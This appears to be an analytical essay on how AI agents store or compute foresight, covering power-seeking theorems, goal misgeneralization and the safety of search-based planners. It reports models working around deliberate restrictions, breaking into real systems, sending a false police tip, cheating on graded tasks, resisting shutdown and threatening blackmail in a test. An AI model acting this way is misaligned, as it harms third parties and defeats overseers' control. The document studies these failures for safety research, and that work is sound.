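When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The training objective therefore doesn't seem to be the cause of the errors. Safe moves are usually good in ordinary games, and the network seems to have learned to prefer them even in positions where they are wrong. This is a drawback of amortization inside a single network, because a rule that works on average overrides a correct calculation about the specific position.

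### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several research groups have studied a type of network called DRC, which learns the game from rewards without an explicit world model. The version they studied most has three layers, runs them three times before every action, and keeps a memory from one action to the next. It solves more levels when it runs for a few extra steps before its first move, which led researchers to suspect that it plans.

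In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call this planning only if the agent forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets.

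The network extended its planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, it began with a route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by changing the plan in its internal activity, so the routes helped determine its actions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead these plans reached. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Some failures came from directions that would have left the box stuck. When they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

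The agent also sometimes walked in circles, especially at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. The detours seem to help by giving the network more time to compute before a push it can't undo.

The network's memory is easier to interpret than most because it consists of many maps with the same layout as the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of these maps store routes. A high number on a square in a "right" map, for example, means a box on that square will move right. The network extends a route using weights that encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger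 activity suppresses the other.

Preventing the 59 route maps from carrying information between steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Memorised responses to familiar boards would not easily explain this result on their own.

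Whether the network performs a search is less clear. Bush and colleagues think its method closely resembles a search that works from both ends at once. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a network as searching only if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The network clearly builds and discards routes while it plays, but nobody has shown that it scores complete alternative routes. Either way, it looks ahead, so its foresight isn't fully amortized.

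Millidge doubted in 2022 that networks with a fixed number of layers could search internally. The Sokoban network partly avoids this limit by reusing its layers and its memory at every step, and its plans reach 50 steps. Leela's network runs its 15 layers only once, and the evidence for look-ahead fades around the seventh move. Sokoban is also more predictable, because it has no opponent and each step changes little. A network whose memory has the same shape as the board may be unusually well suited to planning, and it is easier to study.

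### Planned words in language models

A language model could in principle choose each word without representing any later one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote a seven-word line ending in "rabbit".

Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this no longer rhymed. The model had therefore represented a word about one line ahead and used it to choose the words in between.

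Later studies found that this ability varies widely. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues gave the same kind of task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised its rhymes. On short programming problems, even similar ones, it sometimes planned a later token and sometimes didn't.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models of different sizes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Some of the models planned one word ahead, writing "an" instead of "a" because they already represented the word "accountant". Larger models did this more reliably. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones rarely planned far ahead.

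These results cover look-ahead distances from one word to about one line. The models studied were small or are now old, so the leading models of late 2026 may well plan further ahead. Planning a rhyme is also a much simpler kind of foresight than predicting events in the world, because the model will write the rhyming word itself but has no such control over whether a disk fails.

Language models can also discard a correct answer, much as Leela discards a correct move. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which false examples in a prompt overrode a correct answer that was already readable in a model's middle layers.

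### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If an agent writes that a disk might fail and that it should make a copy, a reader can see that the agent is looking ahead. But this text may omit some of what influenced the action, and recent evidence suggests that models depend on written reasoning less than they used to.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models can solve a growing number of hard problems with no visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining,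 the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. If so, this ability will probably continue to grow even if no developer aims for it.

Neither result shows that the unwritten reasoning is about the future. A model can solve an equation silently without predicting the effects of any action. But if an agent's written reasoning doesn't simulate any futures, that is now weaker evidence that the agent didn't consider any. An agent that makes a backup without comment might be following a habit, or it might have first represented a possible disk failure.

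Patching and probing could help tell these cases apart, but they work best when researchers know what to look for. Jenner and colleagues could examine the activity for the square h4 because they already knew that the rook would deliver checkmate there. Nobody has a list of correct future actions to compare with the internal activity of an agent that will work on a company's files for months.

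## How learned values and habits come to favour power and persistence

An agent can also prepare for the future without representing any particular future event. Money, spare disk space and permission to use a system help with so many tasks that an agent can learn to acquire them without working out what it will use them for. Philosophers call such aims instrumental, because they are valuable for what they make possible. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental ones, and self-preservation is the standard example. Training can also store these aims as values or habits, although people usually picture an agent reasoning its way to them.

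### Why open options get high values

Suppose an agent begins every task by choosing between two states. The first leads to a single outcome. The second lets the agent pick any of three. For each task, the designers draw a reward for each of the four outcomes, uniformly between 0 and 1. The first state is worth 0.5 on average. The best of the other three rewards is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³, so its average is

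$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r_1, r_2, r_3)] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^3)\,dx = 0.75$$

The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any position, so the second state is better in three tasks out of four.

Now suppose the agent sees the rewards only after it has moved, and keeps one value estimate per state for all tasks. Ignoring discounting, training moves the two estimates towards 0.5 and 0.75. From then on, the agent always goes to the second state without needing to consider what it will do there. The number 0.75 contains no record of the tasks that produced it. An agent that knew all four rewards in advance would average 0.8, so the habit of keeping options open loses only 0.05 per task.

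Options are worth having only if the agent uses them well. An agent that chose among the three outcomes at random would average 0.5 in either state and learn no preference. If it found the best outcome half the time and otherwise chose at random, its estimate for the second state would be 0.625. So we should expect the preference for having options to grow as agents become more capable.

The preference also depends on any penalty for entering the second state. A penalty of 0.3 would lower that state's value to 0.45, and the agent would learn to avoid it. An overseer could impose such a penalty by giving low ratings to an agent that takes permissions it doesn't need.

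Similar arithmetic applies to staying switched on, which learned values favour only when the agent expects to gain by it. An agent that has shut down collects no more reward, so the value of that state is 0. If the agent would otherwise receive a reward of 1 at every step, continuing is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. But if no rewards remain and every further step carries a penalty of 0.01, continuing is worth −1 and shutting down is better.

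In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train this preference away. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. In Thorstad's example, pressing it extends an episode from two steps to five. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button because they can reach more coins that way. Cullen and colleagues' agents learn to choose randomly between short and long episodes and to collect as many coins as they can in either. This removes the preference for longer episodes, but the agents give up coins, and Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit if the extra steps could bring ever more coins.

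Selection between whole agents can favour persistence even when no single episode rewards it. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 imaginary stamp-collecting agents that are rewarded each day for that day's stamps. Every 50 days, the developers replace the worst 50 with copies of the best. An agent that gives up some stamps today to collect more next week does worse in daily training but may do better in the selection. The post cites experiments in which selection of this kind sometimes produced agents that acted to benefit later episodes. Developers who test several versions of a model and keep the best one apply a weaker form of this selection.

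### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results about open options. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\, V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \,\right]$$

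The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of its current state. The fraction puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If the agent stays in its chosen outcome forever, the two states in the example have powers of 0.5 and 0.75.

The rewards don't have to come from a uniform distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward goes to one of the three outcomes. Turner and colleagues' proofs use permutations like these, which is why their results hold for "most" reward functions without assuming that any particular one is likely.

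The results apply to shutdown if it is treated as a state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final situations within reach. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

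In these theorems, each agent has one goal, and the tendency appears when we compare agents with different goals. In the earlier example, a single agent faces many goals. Both results depend on counting options in the same way, but only the earlier example is amortized foresight, because the agent's value estimate stores the tendency.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results covered only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the approach to other ways of making decisions, including choices informed by learning. But in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner rejected using such counting arguments to predict what training will produce, listed both papers as irrelevant, and regretted the thousands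 of hours spent on the theorems.

One reason, which Millidge also gave, is that reward updates a network during training without necessarily becoming its aim. Another is that counting the possible functions gives absurd predictions in other cases. For example, almost every function that fits a set of four-digit addition problems gives wrong answers to other additions, so counting predicts that a network trained on those problems will probably not learn to add, but such networks do.

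Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Few of those functions favour shutdown in a new situation with many alternatives, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal doesn't become likely to steal an albino snake just because no one mentioned albino snakes. Networks also apply what they have learned to similar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also by Thorstad, argues that no leading defence of Bostrom's thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the usual fears about AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, but notes that the theorems make substantial assumptions about agents' goals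 and situations, and argues that the theorems are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of gaining near-absolute power.

These are good objections to predicting a network's behaviour by counting possible goals. They are weaker against stored option values, which come from the tasks an agent actually practised. But because stored values depend on those tasks, they don't support a general law that agents favour power, since an agent can learn restraint if its training rewards it.

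Turner's essay also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about long training on the outcomes of complex tasks, Turner agreed that it could be "a very bad idea", though it would not obviously lead to disaster. Developers now train coding agents in roughly this way.

### When a means becomes an end

Training attaches value to whatever reliably comes before a reward, which may not be what the designer intended. In one version of this, called goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training, and competently pursues it in new situations.

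The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. Distance to the coin and distance to the end wall therefore predicted the reward equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran skilfully to the end without collecting it.

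The failure became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough to make an agent collect coins anywhere. In this simple game, the network needed only a little variety to learn which of the two cues mattered.

A game called Keys and Chests is closer to the problem of instrumental aims. The agent earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, every key leads to a reward, so collecting all of them is a good policy. With ten keys and two chests, eight of the keys are useless, but an agent that has learned to value keys highly may go after them anyway.

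*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used this game and others to compare training methods. The researchers never rewarded the substitute goal, but some policies still pursued it competently in levels where it differed from the real one. To counter this, they trained more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, because the two goals tend to differ in those levels. Continued training on such levels would also lower the learned value of a useless key, but nothing corrects that value once training stops.

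Language models can similarly learn tendencies that depend on a cue. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks where cheating could earn a reward. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The cue seems to have been the presence of a grader.

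This case is partly goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes from goal misgeneralization. In goal misspecification, the goal that developers set is an imperfect substitute for what they want. Here the rewards were faulty, and the tendency learned from them then carried over to new tasks.

Such tendencies spread further in some experiments than in others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools. The two experiments used different models and training tasks, so they aren't enough to explain why the results differ.

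### Habits of getting past obstacles

Finishing a long task usually means getting past obstacles, and the alignment researcher Nate Soares considers this skill inseparable from success at such tasks. Training on task completion can turn the skill into a habit that also applies to obstacles people set up on purpose.

Suppose a tool fails halfway through a task. If the agent stops and reports the problem, it earns 0. If it looks for a way round, it succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1. Now suppose that a fraction p of obstacles are deliberate restrictions, that getting round one of these costs 3, and that the agent can't tell them from ordinary faults. Looking for a way round is better on average when

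$$0.3(1-p) - 3p > 0$$

which is true for p below about 9%. If restrictions are rarer than that in training, the agent learns to work around all obstacles, even though the penalty for violating a restriction is ten times the average gain from a workaround. An agent that can recognise restrictions could learn to respect them and still work around faults. Alternatively, developers could give a reward of 0.4 for an accurate report that the task can't be done, which would make stopping the better choice in every case.

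Faulty training tasks make the problem worse, because a workaround may be the only way to get any reward. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic found cheating opportunities, broken tasks or incorrect settings in more than 10% of the environments it used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, apparently as part of Qi and colleagues' study. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and change its own reward function. Before this training, the model didn't do these things to the same degree, which is good evidence that the training contributed.

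In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions its models took on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, after a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run the calculation itself. Several models also used link shorteners to get round a limit on URL length that Anthropic had set partly to block attacks.

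Some of the cases look more like misunderstandings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to leave a form unsent but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. It also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently as example content for a practice task. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. If the habit explanation is right, the behaviour should become less common in models trained afterwards.

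A list of incidents doesn't show how often models stop when they should. One rate comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so we can't apply this rate to ordinary use.

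An incident from January 2026 suggests that the drive to finish is conditional. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally broke the target of a security exercise, which made the task impossible. The model tried to exit eight times, but each attempt failed. It then looked for other ways to finish and broke into a real organisation's computer, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. A working exit might have prevented the attack.

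### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models usually managed to keep answering problems.

The models could have got round the shutdown script out of the same habit that gets them round a broken tool, rather than to preserve themselves. They had instructions to complete a task, and nothing suggested that the shutdown was more than an interruption. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers suggested reinforcement learning on maths and coding as a partial cause.

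The models' responses to clearer instructions mostly support the task-habit reading. Telling them to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three models, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with even clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that complying meant continuing to request problems, and also when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

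A model trying to protect its own existence should have resisted more after the second message. But that message also made it clearer that the developers wanted the shutdown, and all of these results come from one kind of task.

Language models can also copy self-preservation from people's writing. In a 2025 experiment with fictional emails, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now traces this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that its newer models no longer make such threats. If Anthropic is right about the cause, the model copied a response from stories about agents with a reason to survive, whether or not it had one itself.

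Developers can deliberately train a model to value its own persistence, using very short examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on single questions and answers about why their continued operation matters, then tested in 36 longer scenarios. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about a technical incident. The model also recommended keeping itself available during an upcoming migration, citing the knowledge it had built up. The training had carried over from one-line questions to a working conversation, though the model didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

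### Telling a stored tendency from a plan

Changing how much an outcome is worth can help to distinguish an agent that calculates from one that relies on stored values, as in the outcome-devaluation experiments with rats. In the example with four outcomes, suppose the agent learns in advance that the single outcome is worth 0.9. The best of the other three will exceed that only 27% of the time, so an agent that calculates will go to the single outcome. An agent that acts on the stored values of 0.5 and 0.75 will still go to the state that leads to the other three.

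This test is harder to interpret with language models because the new information reaches them as text, and a model may have learned a stored response to a phrase such as "nobody will use these answers". The model could then update rapidly without planning, although one commenter on *Non-myopia stories* calls rapid updating the standard sign of planning. A better test would use information that is unlikely to resemble anything in training and whose consequences take several steps to work out.

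Researchers can also test whether a model resists shutdown when resisting no longer helps it finish a task. If it still resists after the last maths problem, a habit of finishing tasks can't be the explanation. If it stops resisting at that point, it may have been planning to finish or responding to the sight of an unfinished list. Researchers could help separate these explanations by keeping the list but making the remaining problems worthless.

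*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, such as recommending an upgrade when it is the replacement but opposing the same upgrade when it is the one being replaced. This would be evidence of a bias towards its own survival, but it would not show whether the bias was stored or calculated.

Asking the model can't settle the matter, as with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and Anthropic acknowledges this in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Its researchers have therefore looked inside the networks. TechRadar reports that they found unspoken strategic thinking in Claude Mythos Preview, some of it serving unwanted actions, with the clearest examples in early versions. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern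 in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic's team labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. That would fit a stored tendency triggered by pressure, but pressure could also lead a model to plan harder.

A single action can involve both planning and habit. To use the flaw in the university's server, Claude Mythos Preview had to work out several steps in an unfamiliar system, which a simple habit is unlikely to have produced. The decision to continue after the error could still have been a habit. Researchers could test that decision separately by suppressing the model's representation of what would happen if it failed the task and checking whether it still looked for a workaround.

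## Whether compressed foresight is safer than explicit search

Developers can decide, within limits, how much of an agent's foresight to store during training and how much to leave to search. Beren Millidge thought that storing more would probably make agents safer. Millidge argued that a planner that searches with unlimited computing power can depart from everything it has done before if a new plan scores better, so people can control it only through its objective, which has to be right. An amortized policy, by contrast, mostly repeats what earned reward in training.

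Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, gives a similar picture. It describes an agent's values as many separate influences on its choices, each formed by past rewards and active mainly in situations like those in which it formed. An agent that values safe files in this sense makes a copy when it finds unsaved work, but it doesn't search for whatever would make files safest. As Millidge points out, the theory assumes that advanced AI will be more like systems that learn without a world model than like planners.

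### Testing the case for safety

Millidge expects an amortized agent's behaviour to stay close to its past behaviour, because a network can't generalize arbitrarily far from its training data. This limit is a strong safeguard when people wrote the data. But in reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own data, which change as it learns.

Suppose a model behaves in some strange but high-scoring way once in a million attempts. Its developers sample 16 attempts at each task, train the model to reproduce the best one, and repeat the process. If the strange behaviour always scores highest and the model copies the selected attempts perfectly, its probability after k rounds is

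$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{16^k}$$

| Rounds of training | Probability of the strange behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 6 | More than 99.9% |

The model never searches when it acts, yet after six rounds it almost always does something it originally did once in a million attempts. Real training is less efficient, but it shifts behaviour in the same direction. Millidge's claim holds better for behaviour that never comes up in training, because training can't reinforce it. The chess policies described earlier, for example, didn't learn moves to which they had originally assigned a very low probability.

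More computing power may lead a planner to a strange plan, but Millidge argues that it should make an amortized model safer if the training data contain few dangerous actions. Millidge's example is asking a model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training text contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a better model would imitate those guesses more closely.

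This describes pretraining well. In reinforcement learning, the model has no fixed answers to match, and extra training moves it towards whatever earns reward. If the rewards are faulty, as they were in some of Anthropic's training environments, fitting them more closely can make the model cheat more.

Models that reason at length before acting also weaken the claim, because they can spend more computation on a single decision after training. Millidge partly anticipated this when he described written reasoning as a very basic form of planning. But step-by-step reasoning differs from explicit search. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares the two on questions that require following a chain of facts through a database. Agents that scored one step at a time lost accuracy quickly as the chains grew longer, often because they chose a step that looked good immediately but led nowhere useful.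 Agents that looked ahead lost accuracy more slowly. A model that writes pages of reasoning may therefore reach conclusions far from its first answer and still foresee their consequences poorly.

Millidge also thought that amortized agents were much less likely to gain abilities suddenly, since they need a lot of data and improve along predictable curves. Average performance has risen fairly steadily, though fast, but performance on individual tasks is less predictable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Average performance could therefore rise smoothly even if one model always fails a dangerous task and the next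 always completes it.

The best-supported claim is that developers can shape the data as well as the reward. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb. Its developers want it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and they can train it to do so with short conversations. If Anthropic is right that stories about evil AI caused the threats in its blackmail experiment, that also suggests that data matter. Data can do less for a planner, which may learn a more accurate world model from them and still pursue the wrong objective.

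### Reading a plan and reading a number

One advantage of an explicit plan is that someone can read it before the agent acts. If an agent proposes to disconnect a storage volume, delete it and create a new one, the owner might notice that the volume contains the only backups and refuse. If the agent instead has only value estimates, such as 4.1 for deleting the volume and 3.2 for stopping, the owner can see which action it prefers but not what it has overlooked.

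Stored values can also include incentives that nobody intended. In the earlier example, ordinary training reinforces disabling the sensor, so the agent will tend to disable it even if it never thinks about being watched.

Carlsmith considers training in which an agent's updates depend on what happens up to a month after each action. An agent that wanted reward would then have a reason to help take over the process that assigns it, provided the takeover brought reward within the month. But no training on Earth can directly penalise an agent for ignoring the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion. Carlsmith still expects longer training episodes to make very long-term goals somewhat more likely, because the agent gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. Carlsmith calls part of this a hazy intuition. The argument applies less to an agent that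 learns only habits, because it doesn't practise that reasoning.

An amortized agent may also develop its own search, and Millidge acknowledges that we would then overestimate its safety. The chess and Sokoban networks look ahead internally. Millidge also describes a search spread over many runs of the network, in which a language model hides information in its text to use later. He thought this would be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that scratch pads and external memories exist to pass information forward. Agents that work for hours now rely on both.

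Explicit search isn't always easy to check, though. Nobody can review the ten million simulations that KataGo ran before a single move, and the score at the end of each one was a learned estimate. A plan is easy to check if it is short and in ordinary language, and if the agent has to follow it.

When a policy can't be read, the main alternative is to test it. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%. This isn't very reassuring for an agent that will make thousands of decisions, and it doesn't cover unfamiliar cases such as the rings that defeated KataGo.

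### When the objective is wrong

Reading a planner's plans may not be enough protection if its objective is faulty, because a search can find clever ways to exploit the fault. Suppose an agent's objective is to minimise the number of lost files that owners report. A planner might work out that removing the report form would bring the number to zero. A policy trained in offices where the form always worked would have no habit of removing it, and would go on making backups.

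However, the planner is easier to repair. Once the owner notices the mistake and changes the objective to count files actually lost, the planner will use the new objective in its next decision. A policy that had learned to remove report forms would keep doing so until someone retrained it, just as the agent in the earlier example kept making backups after the disk improved. Search is therefore more dangerous than stored values until someone notices the mistake, but less dangerous after that if the agent with stored values can't be retrained quickly.

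Most practical planners are hybrids, and what the search can add depends on how developers combine it with the learned part.

| Combination | What the search can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prior and values guide a search, as in AlphaZero | Actions the prior considered very unlikely, if the search is long enough | Errors in the values can mislead the search |
| The policy makes n attempts and a scorer picks the best | At most an n-fold increase in the probability of any attempt | The scorer may prefer attempts that exploit its faults |
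| The policy proposes an action and a simulator can only veto it | No new actions | Bad actions get through if the simulator misses the problem |
| A search ignores everything after N steps | Plans that pay off within N steps | It ignores any harm that comes later |

The limit in the second row holds because an attempt can be selected only if the policy produces it. If the policy shows a behaviour once in a million attempts, selecting one attempt from each batch of 100 can't yield that behaviour more than once in 10,000 selections. This protection disappears if developers keep training the policy on the selected attempts, as in the example with 16 attempts.

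*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes the arrangement in the last row as a safety feature. The agent can act forever, but its planning model stops after N steps, so it never invests in new capabilities that would be useful only after that. People could also exploit this short-sightedness if they had to fight the agent. But if developers score the final state with an estimate of its long-run value, as chess programs do, the agent can favour investments with distant benefits even though it still looks only N steps ahead.

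The veto seems the safest of these combinations for an agent whose habits are mostly good, because a faulty simulator can block useful work but can't introduce a strange new plan. However, the agent loses the main benefit of search, which is finding good actions that the policy would miss.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

If an agent could do long tasks purely from good habits, developers might never need to give it long-term goals. In 2023, Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that this was very unlikely. People had been asking when those who feared goal-directed AI would change their minds, given that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

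Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People might say a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in. The definition doesn't mention planning, so an agent made entirely of habits could want things in this sense. For example, a chess network that wins without search, however its opponent plays, wants checkmate to some degree.

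Soares expects long tasks to require this kind of persistence because unexpected events keep disrupting plans. An agent that changed its target after every setback would rarely finish anything. An agent also can't prepare a response to every setback in advance. If a biologist runs 20 experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan would have 10^20 branches. In an earlier comment, Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing such plans. "Do an experiment and think about the result" replaces the full set of branches, and the biologist only has to think about the results that occur.

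A trained policy compresses a plan, since it can respond to many situations without listing them. But a surprising result may require a biologist to rethink the theory behind the experiments, which is when a stored response is least likely to work. This is a good reason to doubt that habits alone would be enough for original research, but it doesn't show that the agent must have a long-term goal of its own.

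Soares adds that an agent need not want the thing it was trained for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want things like good food and friendship, and later invented birth control. An AI could similarly finish its tasks in training while pursuing something that was only correlated with success. By then its developers would have built a system that is good at removing obstacles in general, and their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to remove.

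Paul Christiano replied that a system might be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. One test is to ask the same question about Y. If the advice is equally good, the system has a general skill, and the person asking chooses the goal. Christiano agreed that language-model agents could already find ways round obstacles. But arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and Christiano thought Soares's definition made it too easy to confuse wanting in that sense with the ability to get round obstacles.

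A defender of Soares answered that an agent whose goals people can read and change still wants things, and that whether people can control those goals is a separate question. The dispute is therefore partly about what "want" means, and partly about whether skill at long tasks makes an agent more likely to keep its own goals when people give it new ones. Christiano saw no compelling argument that it does. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts was likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it, but he attributed this to the system's general competence and not particularly to the length of its tasks.

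The point about compressed plans also came up in the replies. A person who can't get a complete plan from an AI can still ask for the best next action, report what happens, and ask again. Soares had already considered this. If the AI recommends single actions that nobody understands, the person still has to trust whatever produces them. Asking for one action at a time gives people many chances to object, but they can use them only if they understand the actions.

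Another participant proposed a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how useful it seems for the final result. The AI might then aim only for good ratings, much as employees can help a company reach a goal they don't personally care about. He conceded that long-term work without the dangerous kind of wanting would be less plausible if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people and following procedures engineers wrote. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which makes this concession more important.

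The researcher Steven Byrnes later reviewed Soares's post and voted against including it in a collection of the year's best. Byrnes thought its main insight was correct but not new. That AI doesn't pursue long-term goals on its own is good news for people worried about safety and bad news for people who want it to run companies, and progress on the second group's problem makes the first group's problem worse. But Byrnes saw nothing in the post that should make someone already familiar with these ideas more pessimistic, and listed three ways to avoid the bad outcome:

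- An agent could want to finish a task and also want to act with integrity, with the second want winning when they conflict.
- Its persistence could work in a way that doesn't extend to turning against people.
- People could decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals autonomously.

Shard theory makes the first of these easy to imagine, since it describes an agent as having several learned values that can outweigh each other. Developers would still have to make the right value strong enough to outweigh the others in situations that training didn't cover.

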